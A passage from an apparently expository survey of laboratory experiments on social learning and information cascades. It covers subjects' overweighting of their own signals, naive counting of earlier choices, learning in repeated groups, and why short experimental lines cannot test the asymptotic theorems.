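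A possible explanation is that predecessors gave their advice after seeing their numbers but set their cutoffs before seeing them. Çelen and colleagues tested this with a fourth version, in which subjects saw their number and the previous choice and then chose A or B without setting a cutoff. Accuracy was 63.2 per cent, about the same as with cutoffs. When a subject's number pointed away from her predecessor's choice, she copied him 46.5 per cent of the time. If she had followed the theoretical cutoffs, she would have copied him about 71 per cent of the time. A naive subject, who assumes that her predecessor used only his own number, would copy him 50 per cent of the time, which is much closer to what subjects did.

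Çelen and colleagues have no firm explanation for why advice is so effective. They suggest that giving advice makes people think the problem through again, and that recipients know this. About one piece of advice in six differed from the adviser's own choice, mostly when the adviser had set an extreme cutoff and then drawn a number close to it.

### How strong must other people's evidence be?

Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pools 13 experiments built on the binary model to measure how much people trust their own signals. With so many decisions, he could use subjects' actual behavior to estimate which choice was more likely to be right in each situation, without assuming that anyone was rational.

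A subject who wants to be right should go against her own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average subject did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. When subjects would have done better to follow others against their own signals, most of their decisions were wrong. According to Weizsäcker (2008), an earlier version of the paper, subjects earned 53 per cent of what they could have earned in these situations.

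This threshold helps explain why laboratory cascades start late and break easily. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, when the earlier guesses favor one urn by two and a subject draws a ball that favors the other, the odds are exactly 2 to 1 that her ball is misleading, provided each earlier guess revealed the ball drawn. Real guesses are less reliable guides to the balls drawn, so the true odds are lower. The average subject therefore tends to stick with her own ball at the point where a cascade should begin.

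In a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) objected that Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had fixed it in advance. In a small sample, signals that are right two times in three may by chance be right only half the time, which makes some sensible decisions look like mistakes.

Using the true values, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still rejected the hypothesis that subjects respond correctly to others' actual behaviour, but found that subjects learned from one another much more successfully than Weizsäcker had thought. Subjects still overweighted their own signals, but by less than he had estimated, so the measured size of the bias depends on the method.

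The standard experiment can also show the bias in only one direction. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information* that following the crowd is never a clear mistake in the binary model, even when the majority leads by only one decision, so any errors look like too little imitation.

Cavatorta and colleagues designed a task in which people could also follow others too much. Subjects decided in turn whether to invest in a project that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each had a signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. They saw how many people had already invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in the order. A rational subject with a bad signal invests if she sees at least four investments in a group of ten, or at least seven in a group of 19. A rational subject with a good signal always invests, even if nobody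 else has.

Subjects with bad signals invested less often than they should have once the threshold was reached, which fits the usual pattern of overweighting one's own signal. But in groups of 10 and 19, subjects who saw no investments declined to invest more than half the time. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that these subjects gave their own signals too little weight, so overweighting is not a general trait. In theory, investments should make up almost 60 per cent of decisions in these groups, but they never exceeded 40 per cent.

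The second finding is less striking than it sounds, because in theory subjects gain very little by investing. If everyone behaves rationally and a subject with a good signal sees no investments, investing is the right choice 50.7 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 50.03 per cent in a group of 19. In practice, subjects gave up more by not investing. Many of them declined whatever their signals, so a lack of investments was weaker evidence against the project, and following a good signal was more likely to be right. The bias also remained when Cavatorta and colleagues analysed the data with a model of noisy choice that allows for others' actual behaviour.

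### Why people stick to their own signals

A subject who simply overrates her own signal should give it too much weight both when others agree with it and when they disagree. But *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports that De Filippis and colleagues (2022) found overweighting only when a subject's signal conflicted with what others had done. It also describes an experiment by Angrisani and colleagues (2021), who sought to separate the competing explanations by letting subjects choose from a continuous range, so that each choice showed how much weight they gave to their signal.

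Subjects may also want to help those who choose after them. March and a co-author ran two parallel lines, and later subjects could see the choices made in only one of them. If people follow their own signals partly to inform others, they should do so more often in the visible line. Subjects in that line did go against their own signals significantly less often, but only when the monetary gain from following the crowd was moderately weak. They thus seem to have partly corrected the externality that Banerjee described, at a small cost to themselves.

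Averages may also hide differences between people. March and Ziegelmeyer (2009), in *Behavioral Social Learning*, consider a line in which half the agents weigh evidence correctly, one sixth ignore their own signals, one sixth count them twice and one sixth count them three times. Everyone knows these shares, but not which agents are of which type. After two matching choices, two thirds of agents ignore their own signals and the other third still follow theirs, so a third matching choice adds information.

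If the weights people put on their own signals can be arbitrarily large, there is always someone whose signal outweighs the crowd, so bounded signals work like unbounded ones. Wrong cascades would then be temporary. They would also be temporary if people chose with some random error, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from choices alone.

### Do people notice that others were copying?

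The naive agents in the previous section treat each choice as independent evidence. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2015) tested whether people do this. Each subject saw a private number and reported an estimate of the sum of all the numbers so far, including her own. When subjects moved one at a time and saw every earlier report, the right answer was the last report plus one's own number. About 75 per cent of subjects reported this. The rest overlooked that each earlier report already included the numbers before it, which led to too much imitation and mild losses.

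In a second version, four people moved at a time, which made the arithmetic much harder. Let S₁ be the sum of the first four numbers and S₂ the sum of the next four. Each person in the second group should report S₁ plus her own number, so the second group's four reports add up to 4S₁ + S₂. To find S₁ + S₂, someone in the third group must add up the second group's reports and subtract three times the sum of the first group's reports.

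According to Agranov and colleagues, subjects in the published study rarely subtracted anything and would have done much better on average by ignoring their predecessors. Eyster and Rabin were therefore right, at least here, to doubt that people go against those they observe when reason requires it.

Longer urn experiments support the same conclusion. March and Ziegelmeyer list two regularities that contradict the rational model. The more cascade choices subjects see, the more strongly they believe that choice is correct, and even subjects with highly reliable contrary signals follow long cascades. In the binary model, a long cascade provides no more evidence than a short one, so these subjects should break it.

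Laboratory subjects therefore break short cascades too often and long ones too rarely. Both patterns would arise if a subject counted each earlier choice as 0.4 of her own signal and ignored the possibility that earlier subjects had copied one another. A lead of two choices would then count for only 0.8 of a signal, so she would still follow her own signal when it disagreed, but she would follow a run of ten because it would count for four signals.

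### Groups that meet repeatedly

People who watch one another repeatedly may be able to learn in ways that the standard sequential model, in which each agent gets one signal and chooses once, does not allow. Agranov and colleagues studied 606 subjects, most of them in groups of eight. The members of each group guessed the colour of the same urn for 20 rounds, and after every guess each member received a new signal that was right 60 per cent of the time.

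In one treatment, subjects saw everyone's signals. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses, and they did better. The guesses added no information, so rational subjects would have done equally well in both treatments, and subjects who count repeated information twice would have done worse in the second. Subjects relied on other people's guesses mainly when the signals were nearly balanced, and those with high and low scores on an IQ test did this to a similar extent.

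Agranov and colleagues suggest that subjects benefited because others had already added up the signals. The models in the earlier sections cannot capture this benefit, because everyone in them adds up the evidence without effort or error.

In one further treatment, subjects saw only their own signals. In another, they also saw others' guesses, and did significantly better. By the last round, a perfect reasoner would be right about 81 per cent of the time with only her own signals and more than 99 per cent with all eight members' signals, so subjects had much to learn from others. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four when members saw others' guesses but not their signals, though larger groups did better when everyone saw the signals too. Agranov and colleagues also cite a study of pairs by Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2020), in which seeing the other person's guesses made no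 significant difference.

### What short lines cannot test

Laboratory experiments support several predictions of the rational model. Subjects often follow the majority of their predecessors against their own signals, some cascades settle on the wrong choice, and subjects who choose against the crowd usually have a contrary signal. The model mispredicts how long cascades last and how much people trust a single predecessor.

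Most of the theorems concern infinite lines of agents, but the longest laboratory lines had 40 subjects. Lines that short cannot show whether the chance of a mistake tends to 0, whether choices eventually settle, or whether the expected total number of mistakes is finite.

Even differences that appear early in the line are too small to measure in practice. When all private beliefs are equally common, seeing the full history instead of one predecessor's decision lowers the tenth rational agent's chance of a mistake by only one percentage point. An experimenter would need about 9,400 lines of ten people under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Goeree and colleagues' four main treatments had 322 lines in total.

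Subjects' mistakes also make it hard to test whether bounded and unbounded signals lead to different outcomes. The theorems depend on rare choices against the crowd, made by agents with very strong signals. In the earlier example with private beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, an agent who has seen ten matching choices goes against them only 0.07 per cent of the time if the crowd is right. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, nearly 5 per cent of subjects went against a cascade even though their own ball supported it. At these rates, an experimenter would see about 70 such mistakes for every choice the theorems depend on.
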